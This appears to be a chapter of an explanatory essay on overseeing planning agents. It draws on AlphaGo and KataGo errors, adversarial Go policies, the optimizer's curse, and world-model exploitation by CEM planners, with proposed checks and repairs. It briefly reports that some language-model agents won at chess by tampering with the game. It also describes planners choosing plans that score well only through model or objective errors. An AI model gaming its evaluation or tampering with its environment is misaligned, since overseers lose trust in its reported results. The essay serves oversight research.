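A tree search has to predict the opponent's moves as well as choose its own, and it spends few simulations on replies it rates as improbable. AlphaGo had probably searched very few of the lines that followed from the wedge before Lee played it. After he played it, a new search still chose the wrong reply. Go players discussed the error in a forum thread, *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, where one quotes a tweet in which Hassabis put the mistake at move 79 and said AlphaGo detected it only around move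 87. The same player points to a chart showing that AlphaGo took its usual minute or so to answer the wedge and longer on move 87. An alarm triggered by improbable opponent moves would have gone off about nine moves before AlphaGo's own estimate fell. For the warehouse robot, this means logging improbable events around it as well as its own improbable actions.

It is less clear whether move 78 was objectively strong. Some players in the thread argue that a different reply would have left Lee worse off, though one adds that a professional watching the game had not seen that reply either. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) reports that KataGo would have kept a comfortable lead. Lee's memoir also gives reason to doubt the move's strength. According to Blue Roof Politics' *Lee Se-dol, Go Champion, Looks Back on Defeating AI*, he recalls choosing a move he would not have played against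 a person, to induce a calculation error.

Two anecdotes about different programs suggest that better networks helped more than extra search did in finding a reply to the wedge. *Revisiting Lee Sedol’s match 4 “God move” with Leela Zero* describes an amateur's test of the position on Leela Zero, another open-source program. Even after a million simulations, Leela Zero gave the same immediate replies to the wedge as AlphaGo, and it first departed from AlphaGo's play on move 83. According to wineandgolover's second-hand account in *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, DeepMind's Aja Huang said in a June 2016 talk that a newer AlphaGo found the correct response.

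Hurley writes that DeepMind's team cancelled the next day's sightseeing to look for a bug and found none. The programmers had told reporters that they weren't good enough at Go to test AlphaGo's weaknesses themselves, according to NPR's *After Three Losses, Master Go Player Scores A Win Against Computer* (2016). Finding this weakness took a player of Lee's strength who was trying to make the program fail.

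Other moves in the match were hard to classify even for professionals. Early in game five AlphaGo played a move that looked like a mistake but, according to Google's report, may have been a creative new move. AlphaGo's win doesn't settle the question, because a strong program can win after a bad move. AlphaGo was also known for "slack" moves that gave away points for no visible reason. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen recount that people first took these for errors, then realised that AlphaGo was maximising its chance of winning, regardless of the margin. When it was behind, the same objective led it to gamble. Mile Gu, a researcher whom 9to5Google quoted after game four, explained that a losing AlphaGo would turn to moves that work unless the opponent finds the one right answer.

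So one program made unexpected moves for all three of the reasons the robot's supervisor has to consider. Move 37 was better than people thought, move 79 came from a wrong forecast, and the slack moves came from an objective that differed from the one observers had assumed. The slack moves did no harm, because DeepMind wanted wins rather than large margins. But observers initially took all three kinds of move for mistakes, so a move's oddness gave them very little evidence of the reason for it.

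### A blunder that amateurs can see

Lee beat AlphaGo once, but researchers have since found a way to beat a stronger program, KataGo, repeatedly. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker trained by playing many games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker's search used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It plays Go so poorly that amateurs can beat it.

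The trick depends on how players capture stones. Touching stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. The opponent captures the group by filling its last liberty. The attacker lures KataGo into building a group that forms a closed ring around some of the attacker's stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and fills its liberties. KataGo has time to save the ring, but it plays elsewhere until it is too late and loses every stone in the ring. Human experts have used the method without a computer's help to beat several superhuman programs. Novices can learn to defend against it.

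More search made KataGo harder to beat but did not remove the weakness. A version with a small fix against an unrelated trick lost all 1,048 test games when it played without search, and 95.7% of games with 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any person. With 10 million simulations per move, KataGo without the fix still lost 72% of games. A likely reason is that the value network scores the threatened ring as safe, so lines that leave it undefended look as good as lines that defend it, except where a simulation reaches the capture. This also limits what overseers can learn by rerunning a search at several budgets, because an error that the evaluator makes at every budget won't show up as a difference in the chosen move.

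KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's training games, at first 0.08%, from positions with such rings. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested later versions. The original attacker no longer beat them, but attackers with further training did.

| KataGo version | Defensive training | Simulations per move | Games won by the attacker |
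|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022 | None | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023 | Ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | More ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | Also positions from newer attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
| Tseng and colleagues' own | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

The attackers differ from row to row, so the table can't show whether one version is safer than another, but it does show that none was safe. In the nine-round defence, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker, and the researchers trained a stronger attacker after each round. The final version usually beat the earlier attackers, but at 512 simulations it lost 81% of games to a new attacker that had used less than 5% as much computing power. That attacker did worse when KataGo searched more.

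Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a transformer. The new program reached professional strength but lost to the same kind of attack. They now suspect the training method, because a program that plays only itself may never face an opponent who makes such rings matter. As of late 2026, no later defence appears to have held against a freshly trained attacker, so the problem is best treated as unsolved.

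To a person, the variants of the attack differ only slightly and are about equally easy to stop. But after KataGo learned to handle one, it still lost to the next. Passing tests on known failures is therefore little evidence that an agent will handle similar ones. People far weaker than KataGo can see that the ring is in danger, so an overseer doesn't have to be better than an agent overall to catch some of its worst errors. But they have to look at the board and trust what they see, even when KataGo rates its own position as winning.

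### Sacrifices, fortresses and lessons for grandmasters

Chess engines surprise people most often by giving up pieces. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned chess by playing itself, starting with only the rules. Its lead researcher, David Silver, says in *How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own* (MIT Technology Review, 2019) that it exhibits "the essence of creativity." *Game Changer* (Sadler and Regan, 2019) describes how it gave up pawns and pieces against the engine Stockfish to put lasting pressure on the enemy king or to leave enemy pieces with nowhere useful to go. A reviewer can check an ordinary sacrifice by following the moves until the material is won back. AlphaZero often didn't win it back for many moves, so the reviewer had to trust a judgement about the position or wait for the game to end.

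Engines are also known to misjudge *fortresses*, positions in which the side with fewer pieces builds a barrier that the other side can't break. A strong human player may see that nobody can make progress and call the game a draw, while an engine may keep reporting a winning advantage because it has more pieces. Sandmann and colleagues note that Leela's search scores checkmates and draws by rule exactly, without the network. But a fortress usually becomes a draw by rule only through repetition or after 50 moves by each side without a capture or pawn move. That is often too far ahead for the search to reach, so the score depends on the network's estimate. If an engine reports the same large advantage for 30 moves and nothing on the board changes, a reviewer can suspect a fortress.

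Variety among engines helps somewhat. In *Diversifying AI* (2023), Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues trained a group of AlphaZero players to play in different styles. Together they solved twice as many challenging puzzles as the ordinary AlphaZero, including some designed to defeat engines. The researchers knew the answers, so they could tell which puzzles had been solved. When several planners propose different plans for the warehouse robot, someone has to pick the right one without a known answer.

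People may also be able to learn new concepts from an engine. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested this in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2025). They looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal activity that separate lines its search chose from lines it rejected, and treated each pattern as a concept. To test for novelty, they kept only concepts that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games. They also required that a weaker version of the network could learn each concept from examples. Four top grandmasters then solved puzzles that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles on the same concepts.

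All four chose AlphaZero's move more often in the last round than in the first, with gains of between 6 and 42 percentage points. Each round had only about a dozen puzzles per player, and there was no control group, so practice or luck could account for part of the gain. The score also measures agreement with AlphaZero, so a grandmaster who had learned to imitate one of its errors would have scored better too. The study is evidence that experts can come to anticipate an engine's unfamiliar choices, which makes those choices easier to review, but it doesn't show that the experts could tell good ones from bad ones.

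### How human play changed

Go professionals began copying AlphaGo before they could explain its moves. Nextgov's *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans* (2017) describes tournament players trying its unorthodox openings, including an early invasion of the corner. Nobody fully understood how some of these openings led to wins, and players were not yet winning consistently with them, perhaps because they didn't know how to follow them up. By 2020, Egri-Nagy and Törmänen described human players' style as a blend of human and AI play.

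Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured part of this change in professional games from 1980 to 2026. For each position, they used KataGo to estimate how strongly the unsettled parts of the board depended on one another, a quantity they call tension. High tension means one move can affect several fights at once. Tension was fairly stable until 2007, then rose, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and settled at a higher level than before. The rise began about eight years before AlphaGo's match, so AlphaGo can't have caused all of it, though weaker Go programs were already improving by then. Players still made more errors as fights accumulated in the middle of the game, while the engines' error rates stayed low.

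Cerioli and colleagues summarise earlier studies that link exposure to AI with better and more novel moves, but also with convergence on fewer patterns. Lee is ambivalent about learning from AI. In Asia Business Daily's *It Felt Like Playing Tennis Against a Wall*, he compares studying Go with AI to looking at the answer sheet.

Human play changes over time, which complicates using it as a reference. A policy trained on games from 2015 would give some of the moves AlphaGo often played very different probabilities than one trained on games from 2026, so any log of how surprising a move is relative to human play should include the dates of the games. Reviewers change too. A professional who accepts a corner invasion in 2026 may understand it better than colleagues did in 2016, or may just have seen engines play it often. In the second case, the professional's approval adds little to the engine's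 own evaluation.

### What the games leave out

AlphaGo searched with the true rules of Go rather than a learned model of how the board changes. When it considered move 37, it could choose the wrong lines to follow or misjudge who was winning, but it could not be wrong about the position a sequence of moves would produce. The warehouse robot can make both of those mistakes and can wrongly predict whether the box will land upright or tip. Go also has an exact definition of winning, and AlphaGo could win only by playing, whereas some language-model agents have won at chess by tampering with the game.

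Mistakes also had minor consequences. Hassabis told Fast Company Middle East (2026) that games let people practise something important many times in an environment that is "serious, but not serious." AlphaGo's mistake at move 79 lost it one game, and it won the next two days later.

Most importantly, experts could check the moves afterwards. Fan Hui, whom AlphaGo had beaten in 2015, and the professionals Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang analysed the five match games and three that AlphaGo had played against itself. American Go E-Journal's *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After “Exhaustive Analysis”* (2016) reported that DeepMind published their work in September 2016. The commentaries present AlphaGo's assessments alongside human analysis. In the game five commentary, part of Google DeepMind's *Challenge Match*, the veteran professional Nie Weiping tests an opening by *tewari*, a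 traditional method in which players reorder the moves or cancel them in pairs to see whether any stone was wasted. He concludes that AlphaGo had judged the position correctly. His conclusion is valuable evidence because tewari doesn't depend on AlphaGo's calculations.

Some Go endgames have been solved exactly. Husna (2024) compared KataGo with these solutions and found that it had difficulty competing against an exact solver, so even a superhuman program can be measurably wrong where the correct answer is known. Earlier in the game, players mostly rely on other engines to check a move, and these are less independent than they look. Wang and colleagues' attack on KataGo also beat other superhuman programs without being retrained against them. KataGo's agreement with move 37 is therefore weaker evidence for the move than agreement from a program built on different principles would be.

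Each of these checks has a possible but weaker substitute in the warehouse. Players can set up a position again and try another move, while the robot's engineers can repeat the drop with an empty carton, which may not fall like a full one. A second world model could replace the second engine if it learned from different data and doesn't share the first one's errors. Measurements of the result could replace the final score, but people have to decide beforehand that broken glasses are worth measuring. Time is harder to replace, because the commentaries on eight games came out six months after the match, while the robot's supervisor has to judge the plan before the box falls, using forecasts from a model that may be wrong.

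## Finding plans that work only because the world model is wrong

The supervisor judging the plan to knock the box onto the belt sees an excellent predicted score. That score is weak evidence that the plan is good, because the search chose the plan out of thousands for scoring well, and a plan can also score well because the world model overestimates it.

### Why the highest prediction is usually too high

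Suppose the robot compares several plans that would all turn out equally well. Its world model's prediction for each plan is right on average, but has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The more plans the robot compares, the more the highest prediction overstates how well that plan would turn out. The overestimate is about 1.5 points with 10 plans, 2.5 with 100, and 3.2 with 1,000.

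Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They studied it in decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of each option and recommend the option with the highest estimate. That option tends to be worth less than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased.

In the example the overestimate costs the robot nothing, because the plans are equally good. When their true values differ, an error can lift a worse plan above a better one. The loss, or regret, is the true value of the best plan minus the true value of the chosen one. Qu and colleagues prove a limit on it:

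regret ≤ error on the chosen plan − error on the best plan

where each error is the predicted value minus the true value. The chosen plan's prediction is at least as high as the best plan's, so the two errors have to make up the whole true difference. A world model can therefore be wrong about thousands of plans and do no damage if it is right about these two. But nobody knows beforehand which two they will be, and the search tends to choose a plan with a large error.

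The curse is weaker when the plans really differ. In corrected simulations that Smith and Winkler (2007) published, the expected disappointment shrank as the true values of the options moved apart. Suppose the true values of 100 plans vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, the same as the prediction errors. The winner's predicted lead over the average plan is then about 3.5 points, and half of it is real. If the true values vary by only 0.2 points, the predicted lead is about 2.6 points, of which only 0.1 is real. For bell-shaped distributions and independent errors, the real share of the lead is

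(spread of true values)² / [(spread of true values)² + (spread of errors)²]

Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which in this example means multiplying each plan's lead by the real share. They call such methods "disciplined skepticism". The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) points out that the analysis is hierarchical, meaning it treats the options as draws from a common distribution and uses all of them to judge each one.

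The correction changes the robot's choice only when some predictions are less reliable than others. Suppose gripping the sides of the box has a predicted lead of 2 points with a typical error of 0.5, while knocking it off the shelf has a predicted lead of 3 with a typical error of 2. If true values vary by 1 point, the corrected leads are 1.6 and 0.6, so the robot should grip. The typical error for each plan is hard to know, though. MuZero's larger errors on unlikely actions are a reason to discount surprising plans more, but an overseer can't determine from them how much more.

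### The cross-entropy method, round by round

Many robot planners repeat this selection dozens of times within one decision. DINO-WM's planner, which uses the cross-entropy method (CEM), runs 30 rounds and keeps the best 30 of 300 plans in each. A plan for the block-pushing task has 25 movements of two numbers each, so the planner keeps a bell curve for each of the 50 numbers. The curves start equally wide and centred on the same neutral value. In each round, the planner draws candidate plans from the curves and ranks them by *predicted cost*, the distance from the predicted end to the goal. It then moves the centre of each curve to the average of that number across the 30 best plans and sets the curve's width to the number's spread across them. After the last round, it returns the centres of the curves as the plan.

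In the early rounds the candidates differ greatly, so a low predicted cost mostly identifies plans that really are better. In later rounds the candidates become more alike, and a growing part of the remaining differences in predicted cost can be prediction error, but the search selects just as strictly. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measured this change by executing 50 candidates from a round in a simulator. At round 10, 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs, compared with only 44% at round 20.

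### When a longer search makes the plan worse

Tian and colleagues ran the cross-entropy method (CEM), a search algorithm, on 148 problems from Wall, a task in which a simulated agent has to go through a door between two rooms. They used DINO-WM as the world model and executed the plan after every round of search. The plan reached the goal in 56% of problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30, and 28% after 60. The predicted cost kept falling over the first 30 rounds, so the plan was improving by the model's own measure.

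Tian and colleagues call a plan *adversarial* if the world model predicts it will reach the goal but it fails when carried out. The term comes from adversarial examples, which are images that someone has optimised to make a classifier mislabel them with high confidence. On 61 Wall problems, they could directly compare a working plan with the failing plan that replaced it, and the world model scored the failing plan as better every time.

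They repeated the experiment with 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. Some used MPPI, a planner similar to CEM that gives more weight to candidates with lower predicted costs when it updates its plan. The table shows how many problems the plan from at least one round solved, and how many of those the final plan failed.

| Task | Planner and world model | Share lost | Solved problems that the final plan failed |
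|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | MPPI with DINO-WM | 68% | 75 of 111 |
| Wall | CEM with DINO-WM | 52% | 64 of 122 |
| Reacher (moving a jointed arm) | CEM with LeWM | 47% | 64 of 137 |
| Wall | MPPI with JEPA-WM | 32% | 35 of 110 |
| Cube (moving a cube with a robot arm) | MPPI with LeWM | 17% | 25 of 151 |
| Cube | CEM with LeWM | 16% | 25 of 152 |
| Wall | CEM with JEPA-WM | 14% | 15 of 104 |
| Block pushing | CEM with LeWM | 8% | 15 of 178 |
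| TwoRoom (two rooms and a door) | CEM with LeWM | 7% | 12 of 165 |
| TwoRoom | MPPI with LeWM | 7% | 13 of 185 |
| Block pushing | CEM with JEPA-WM | 6% | 3 of 48 |
| Block pushing | CEM with DINO-WM | 0% | 0 of 46 |
| PointMaze (navigating a maze) | CEM with DINO-WM | 0% | 0 of 50 |

Seven combinations lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had already solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. The same planner with the same world model lost half of its solved problems on Wall and none on PointMaze, so a good result on one task is weak evidence of a good result on another.

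The DINO-WM results on Wall come from a mismatch in the training data. For each unit of action, the agent moves two units in the images but only one in the stored positions. The world model learned both rates, so it predicted only half the true change in position, and the search planned movements that were too large. Results on the usual validation test looked normal. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, success rose to 82% and the share of lost problems fell to 5%. Other models may not contain such a large error, so the fall from 56% to 39% may not be typical. The case also suggests that when failed plans have something in common, such as oversized movements, engineers can look for a related fault in the data.

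These figures are for a single search, but robots often look again and replan. The released procedure for Wall stops each search after 10 rounds and allows replanning. With that procedure, CEM had solved 88% of problems by its second plan. Replanning helps when the first mistake is reversible, but it would not help the warehouse robot once the glasses are broken.

Overseers want to recognise an adversarial plan before the robot carries it out. Tian and colleagues tested several warning scores on problems that an earlier round had solved. They measured how often a randomly chosen failing plan received a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing gives 50%. The predicted cost achieved 51% on Wall and 55% on Cube. The distance from the predicted end to the nearest training example did slightly worse than guessing, and the best of several other novelty scores reached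 56% on Wall and 63% on Cube. Scores based on the size of the planned movements reached 61% and 63% on Wall, but at most 56% on Cube.

The predictions reveal so little because the search has optimised them to look like success. On Cube, 95% of the adversarial plans had a predicted end state as close to the training data as a real image would be. So a picture of the predicted result would probably not help the supervisor much either, because it would show the box standing neatly on the pallet whether or not the plan would work.

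### Testing how often the search loses a good plan

Although no score identified single bad plans reliably, engineers can measure how often a planner produces them. Tian and colleagues' test works as follows.

1. Choose about 50 problems, each with a start and a goal, and keep them separate from those for the final evaluation.
2. Run the planner once on each problem with its usual search budget, and save the plan that it would return after every round.
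3. Carry out each saved plan from the same starting state, and record whether it reaches the goal.
4. Count the problems that at least one saved plan solved.
5. Among those, count the ones that the final plan fails. This number divided by the number in step 4 is the planner's *adversarial rate*.

For CEM with DINO-WM on Wall, the rate is 64 out of 122, or 52%. The test requires no change to the planner or the world model. For the 10 combinations with a separate set of problems, it sorted the planners into the same two groups as the full evaluation, with rates above 10% in one group and below 8% in the other.

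The main difficulty is running the trials. Fifty problems with 30 rounds each require 1,500 executions, all from exactly repeatable starting states. This is easy in a simulator but slow or dangerous with real equipment. The warehouse engineers could instead test just the plans from rounds 5, 10, 20 and 30, using empty cartons and a padded floor, but they would miss some plans that worked only briefly.

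A low loss rate also has a narrow meaning. The count leaves out problems that no round solved (26 of the 148 on Wall), so a planner that never finds a working plan would record no losses. Zero losses in 50 solved problems is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true loss rate of nearly 6%. The test checks only whether the plan reached the goal, so a plan that delivers the box with broken glasses inside counts as a success.

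### Whether a more accurate model would be enough

Better training makes a world model's errors smaller, but it's unlikely to remove them all. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines what follows mathematically. A world model is *exploitable* for a given task and set of policies if the set contains two policies, A and B, such that

A is better than B in reality, and B is better than A according to the world model.

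A world model is exploitable if it ranks a worse policy above a better one, because an agent that trusts the model would then prefer the worse policy. A model that overrates every policy by the same amount is harmless because the ranking doesn't change, but even tiny errors can make a model exploitable if they change the ranking.

The main theorem covers any set of policies that includes some policy together with all slight variations of it. On such a set, a world model is exploitable unless the predicted and real values rank all the policies identically, or one of the two values is the same for every policy. At each policy, the proof compares the direction of change that raises the real value fastest with the direction that raises the predicted value fastest. If these directions differ, some small change raises the predicted value but lowers the real one, so the model misranks the original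 and changed policies. If the directions agree everywhere, the two rankings must be the same.

Restricting the agent to policies that come within some margin of the best does not avoid the problem, because that set still contains slight variations. Restricting it to policies that nearly always take the same action in a given situation doesn't avoid it either. The theorem doesn't cover a short list of approved policies, but a counterexample shows that some finite lists have no safe world model that differs from reality in any interesting way. In this respect world models are harder to make safe than reward functions, since under mild conditions every finite list has a simplified reward that never reverses the true ranking. Overseers of a short list can avoid the problem by trying every policy on it in reality.

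The theorem proves that a misranked pair exists. It doesn't show that a search will find the pair, or that the difference will matter. A second result therefore ignores small reversals and counts only those in which the world model and reality each prefer their own favourite by more than a tolerance ε. Let the reward at each step lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest error in the model's predicted probabilities for any situation and action, measured as the share of probability in the wrong place. No reversal larger than ε can occur if the agent's effective planning horizon is at most

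H = [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts rewards for each step of delay. With ε = 1, equal to the largest reward the agent can earn in one step, the safe horizon is 11 steps when δ = 0.01, about 33 when δ = 0.001, and 101 when δ = 0.0001. So planning ten times as far requires a model about a hundred times as accurate.

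These numbers depend on assumptions that robot planners rarely meet. The theory assumes a finite number of states and actions, and δ is the model's largest error in any situation, including situations that appear in no data. Suppose the real box is certain to land in one position and the model assigns probability 1 to a position a millimetre away. All of the predicted probability is then in the wrong place, so δ is 1 and the safe horizon is only 2 steps, even if the millimetre is harmless. Engineers can't use this formula to calculate a safe horizon for a camera-based robot. It supports the more modest advice to shorten the horizon when the model is poor and not to treat a low average error as proof that the model ranks plans correctly.

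### What the repairs need and where they fail

Tian and colleagues compared several repairs on Wall, each with CEM's full 30 rounds unless it stopped the search early.

| Repair | What it needs | Success on Wall |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 39% |
| Clip every movement to the range in the training data | That range | 52% |
| Stop at the round that did best on separate problems | Executed trials | 56% |
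| Penalise plans on which five predictors disagree | Four more trained predictors | 61% |
| Round-trip check | A small extra network and the training data | 76% |
| Fine-tune on corrected positions | Knowledge of the labelling error | 82% |

Clipping removes only plans with oversized movements. On Cube, only 3% of movements were outside the training range before clipping, so the adversarial rate stayed at 16%, and success fell slightly. The search can still find sequences of individually ordinary movements whose outcomes the model predicts wrongly.

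If separately trained models in an ensemble predict different results for a plan, at least one of them is wrong, and the planner can avoid that plan. But the planner can't detect an error that all the models share this way. Shared errors may be one reason for the moderate result on Wall, if the extra predictors learned from the same mislabelled positions.

The *round-trip check* compares a plan with its own forecast. Engineers train a small network on recorded data to look at two successive states and work out the total movement between them. During the search, the network reads the states that the world model predicts for each candidate, and the planner compares the inferred movement with the planned one. If a plan tells the arm to move 80 cm but the predicted scenes imply only 40 cm, the mismatch raises the plan's cost:

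adjusted cost = predicted cost + weight × mismatch

The planner then chooses a working plan over an adversarial one whenever the difference in their penalties exceeds the world model's error in favour of the adversarial plan. The world models in the study predict one state for every block of five movements, and many different sequences lead to the same state, so the network estimates only the block's total movement. On TwoRoom, it explained 96% of the variation in the totals, while a network that estimated individual movements did no better than always guessing their average.

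Besides the gain on Wall, the check raised CEM's success on Cube from 64% to 79%, and MPPI's success with JEPA-WM on Wall from 56% to 94%. On the tasks where the researchers timed it, planning took 0.2% to 3.1% longer. On Reacher, where movements don't simply add up, success rose only from 37% to 41%. Where the search was already sound, the check brought no significant gain and sometimes seemed to do harm; success in PointMaze fell from 100% to 92%. Engineers should therefore measure the adversarial rate before adding the check.

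More search also makes the check less effective in some cases. On Wall, success with the check fell from 76% after 30 rounds of search to 65% after 60. The check can also only find forecasts that don't fit the planned movements. If the robot's world model predicts the arm's path correctly and is wrong only about whether the box tips over, the forecast fits the movements and the plan passes.

#### Training on what the planner does

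A more direct repair is to train the world model on what really happens when the agent follows its plans. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*. Their planner calculates how a small change to each movement would affect the predicted cost, then adjusts all the movements to lower it, rather than drawing random candidates. In PointMaze this planner reduced the predicted cost, but the true distance to the goal hardly improved. CEM showed almost no such gap there, which fits its adversarial rate of zero on that task but not its record on Wall.

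Their first method, *Online World Modeling*, runs the planner, carries out its plan in a simulator, adds the true result to the training data and trains the model further. It mostly failed. Success stayed at 76% on block pushing and 80% on Wall, and rose from 68% to 88% in PointMaze, still below CEM's 92%.

Their second method, *Adversarial World Modeling*, needs only the recorded data. For each recorded step, it finds the small change to the state and action that most increases the model's prediction error, and trains the model to predict the recorded next state despite that change. Gradient planning then reached 98% in PointMaze and 96% on Wall, where CEM had 82%, and it matched or nearly matched CEM on block pushing and on two tasks with rope and granular material. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the difference to a smoother predicted cost. Adversarial training removed many small dips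 where the planner used to get stuck, while the extra simulator data left them in place. Training with changes that are too large makes planning worse, and the researchers have not yet tried the method on real robots.

Training on the planner's own experience can still work, as Qu and colleagues' driving system SAFER shows. Before its planner starts driving, the world model learns from staged failures in simulation. Some come from partly trained drivers, whose mistakes are simulated until the consequences appear. Others come from scripts that override a competent driver for a few steps, for example by keeping the throttle on when it would brake. The scripts do this only while the driver could still stop in time. At every state, an expert driver (in one of the two simulators, another trained AI agent) supplies the action it would have taken and an estimate of how well things would go from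 there.

Later the model learns from the planner's own driving. The engineers update the predicted dynamics, rewards and collision risk, because the simulator records the actual outcomes. They keep the expert's value estimates frozen, because estimates learned from the planner's own results would compound their errors. Qu and colleagues report that updating the reward and risk predictions as well as the dynamics made every type of collision rarer. On test routes in the CARLA simulator, SAFER completed 95% of the route on average, more than any method they compared it with.

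In driving data, hard braking tends to occur near danger, so a risk predictor can learn that braking causes collisions, and a planner that relies on it would then avoid braking. To prevent this, the engineers penalised the predictor whenever it rated a copy of a manoeuvre with harder braking as riskier than the original. A person who understands driving can add such a rule without knowing which plans the search will find. The whole approach needs an expert that can judge any state and a place where failures are safe. If the updates continue after the overseers' review, the world model that scores the plans is no longer the one they tested.

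#### Giving the model better plans to choose from

The remaining repairs change the candidate plans and leave the world model as it is. In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a world model that misleads a search can still compare plans well. They saved 300 situations from a maze task with a simulated four-legged robot. In each, they executed eight plans from each of three sources and checked whether the model had ranked them correctly.

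| Source of the eight plans | Rank correlation with real results | Model picks the best plan (chance: 12.5%) | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long gradient search | −0.03 | 12.0% | 17.4 |
| Recorded movements from similar situations | 0.41 | 27.0% | 1.9 |
| A network that proposes plans for the current goal | 0.28 | 22.0% | 1.2 |

The same model was useless for ranking plans that a long search had optimised against it, but it ranked the others moderately well. The recorded movements were the easiest to rank, but they led to the worst results because nobody had chosen them for the current goal. The network's proposals gave the best results.

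CriticJEPA therefore uses the world model as a critic. A network trained on recorded movements and where they led proposes complete plans, and the world model predicts their results and picks one. In one version, the planner first improves each proposal with five small gradient steps and a penalty for moving away from the original. Across three world models, this version solved 89.1% of the maze tasks, compared with 67.6% for the long search, and used about a twenty-sixth of the computation. A single proposal without the critic succeeded in only 44.7%, so the world model contributed a great deal. Liu and colleagues also found that two gradient steps worked better than twenty in a test on one model. Better candidates were not enough on a three-level version of the block-pushing task, where success more than doubled but reached only 22.7%.

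*Back on Track* (Crosby, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to an existing robot policy. The system monitors the policy and lets a planner take over briefly when progress stalls. CEM starts from the policy's proposed action and varies it only in directions common in the recorded data. Across 3,000 simulated trials, success rose from 72.6% to 81.5%. The takeovers rescued 369 trials that the policy would have failed, but ruined 102 in which it would have succeeded. A real robot arm succeeded in opening a lunchbox 40% of the time without the system and 60% with it.

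Starting near the policy reduced exploitation but didn't end it. In one task, the world model wrongly predicted that the gripper had grasped a thin wine bottle, and the robot sometimes knocked the bottle over. That was the only one of ten tasks on which the system did worse than the policy alone. Crosby and colleagues also judged progress by averaging five networks. On four of the tasks, using a single network instead lowered success from 82.3% to 74.0%, so ensembles seem to help with errors in the evaluator too.

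All proposals drawn from data keep the search close to what the world model was trained on, so the search may miss an unusual plan that would actually have worked.

### Failures that come from the search itself

Some agents fail because the search misses plans that the world model would have rated correctly. Yin and colleagues define a *search error* as a failure that another planner could have avoided with the same world model, evaluator and budget. They count the remaining failures as *model errors*. Their new search method cut failures from 135 to 61, so search errors accounted for at least 55% of the original failures, or at least 38% allowing for chance at 95% confidence.

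The weakness was in how CEM drew its candidates. It chose each of the five movements in a block independently, so they tended to cancel out, while in the training data successive movements mostly go the same way. At the start of the search, only 4.7% of its blocks had an average movement along a given direction as large as is typical of the training data. The new method draws one movement and repeats it for the whole block, which raises the figure to 37%. Searching more would not have had the same effect. On Wall, Tian and colleagues found no significant gain from tripling the number of candidates, and doubling the number of rounds made the result worse.

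What Yin and colleagues call search error also includes some model exploitation, because a different planner may avoid the plans that the model overrates. They found a clear case with a planner that carries out the single best-scoring candidate. On 24 block-pushing tasks with repeated movements, its plans ended about four times as far from the goal as predicted, by the model's own measure of distance, and it solved 6 tasks. CEM, which returns the average of its best 30 candidates, solved 21 with the same world model and repeated movements, and the model's predictions for its plans were nearly right. Averaging seems to protect the planner from the largest error in any one candidate.

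Scoring a plan at the wrong moment can also make a good world model look bad. Many planners predict, for example, 25 steps ahead and score the final state, but carry out only the first few steps before planning again. Vesessook and Yang, in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, report that performance on two standard tasks recovered when the planner scored the state at which the agent would replan. On a navigation task where the direct route is misleading, scoring a single state this way gave at most 26.5% success. Planning through intermediate waypoints, with a separate controller to reach each one, gave between 78.8% and 92.7%.

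Engineers can often tell these causes apart after a failed trial if they have a demonstration that works. They run the demonstration through the world model and compare its predicted score with the failed plan's. If the demonstration scores better, the search missed a better-scoring plan. If the failed plan scores better, they compare its predicted outcome with what happened. If the model predicted that a box would land upright and it tipped over, the world model is probably at fault. If everything happened as predicted and the evaluator still scores the result above the demonstration's, the objective is at fault.

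## Finding plans that meet the stated objective but not its purpose

When the objective is flawed, a better world model can make a robot behave worse. For example, the warehouse robot might compare two plans for moving a box of glasses to the pallet, using an evaluator that scores them only by how many seconds the box takes to get there.

| Plan | Forecast of a poor world model | Forecast of an accurate world model | Glasses |
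|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the box | 42 seconds | 40 seconds | Intact |
| Knock it onto the belt | 90 seconds | 15 seconds | Broken |

The poor model wrongly predicts that the box will jam the belt, so the robot carries it and the glasses survive. The accurate model predicts a quick trip, so the robot knocks the box down and breaks the glasses. The model may predict the breakage, but the evaluator doesn't count it. If an overseer responds by ordering more training data for the world model, the robot will keep breaking glasses. If the evaluator is instead changed to add more than 25 seconds for a broken box, the robot with the accurate model will go back to carrying the box.

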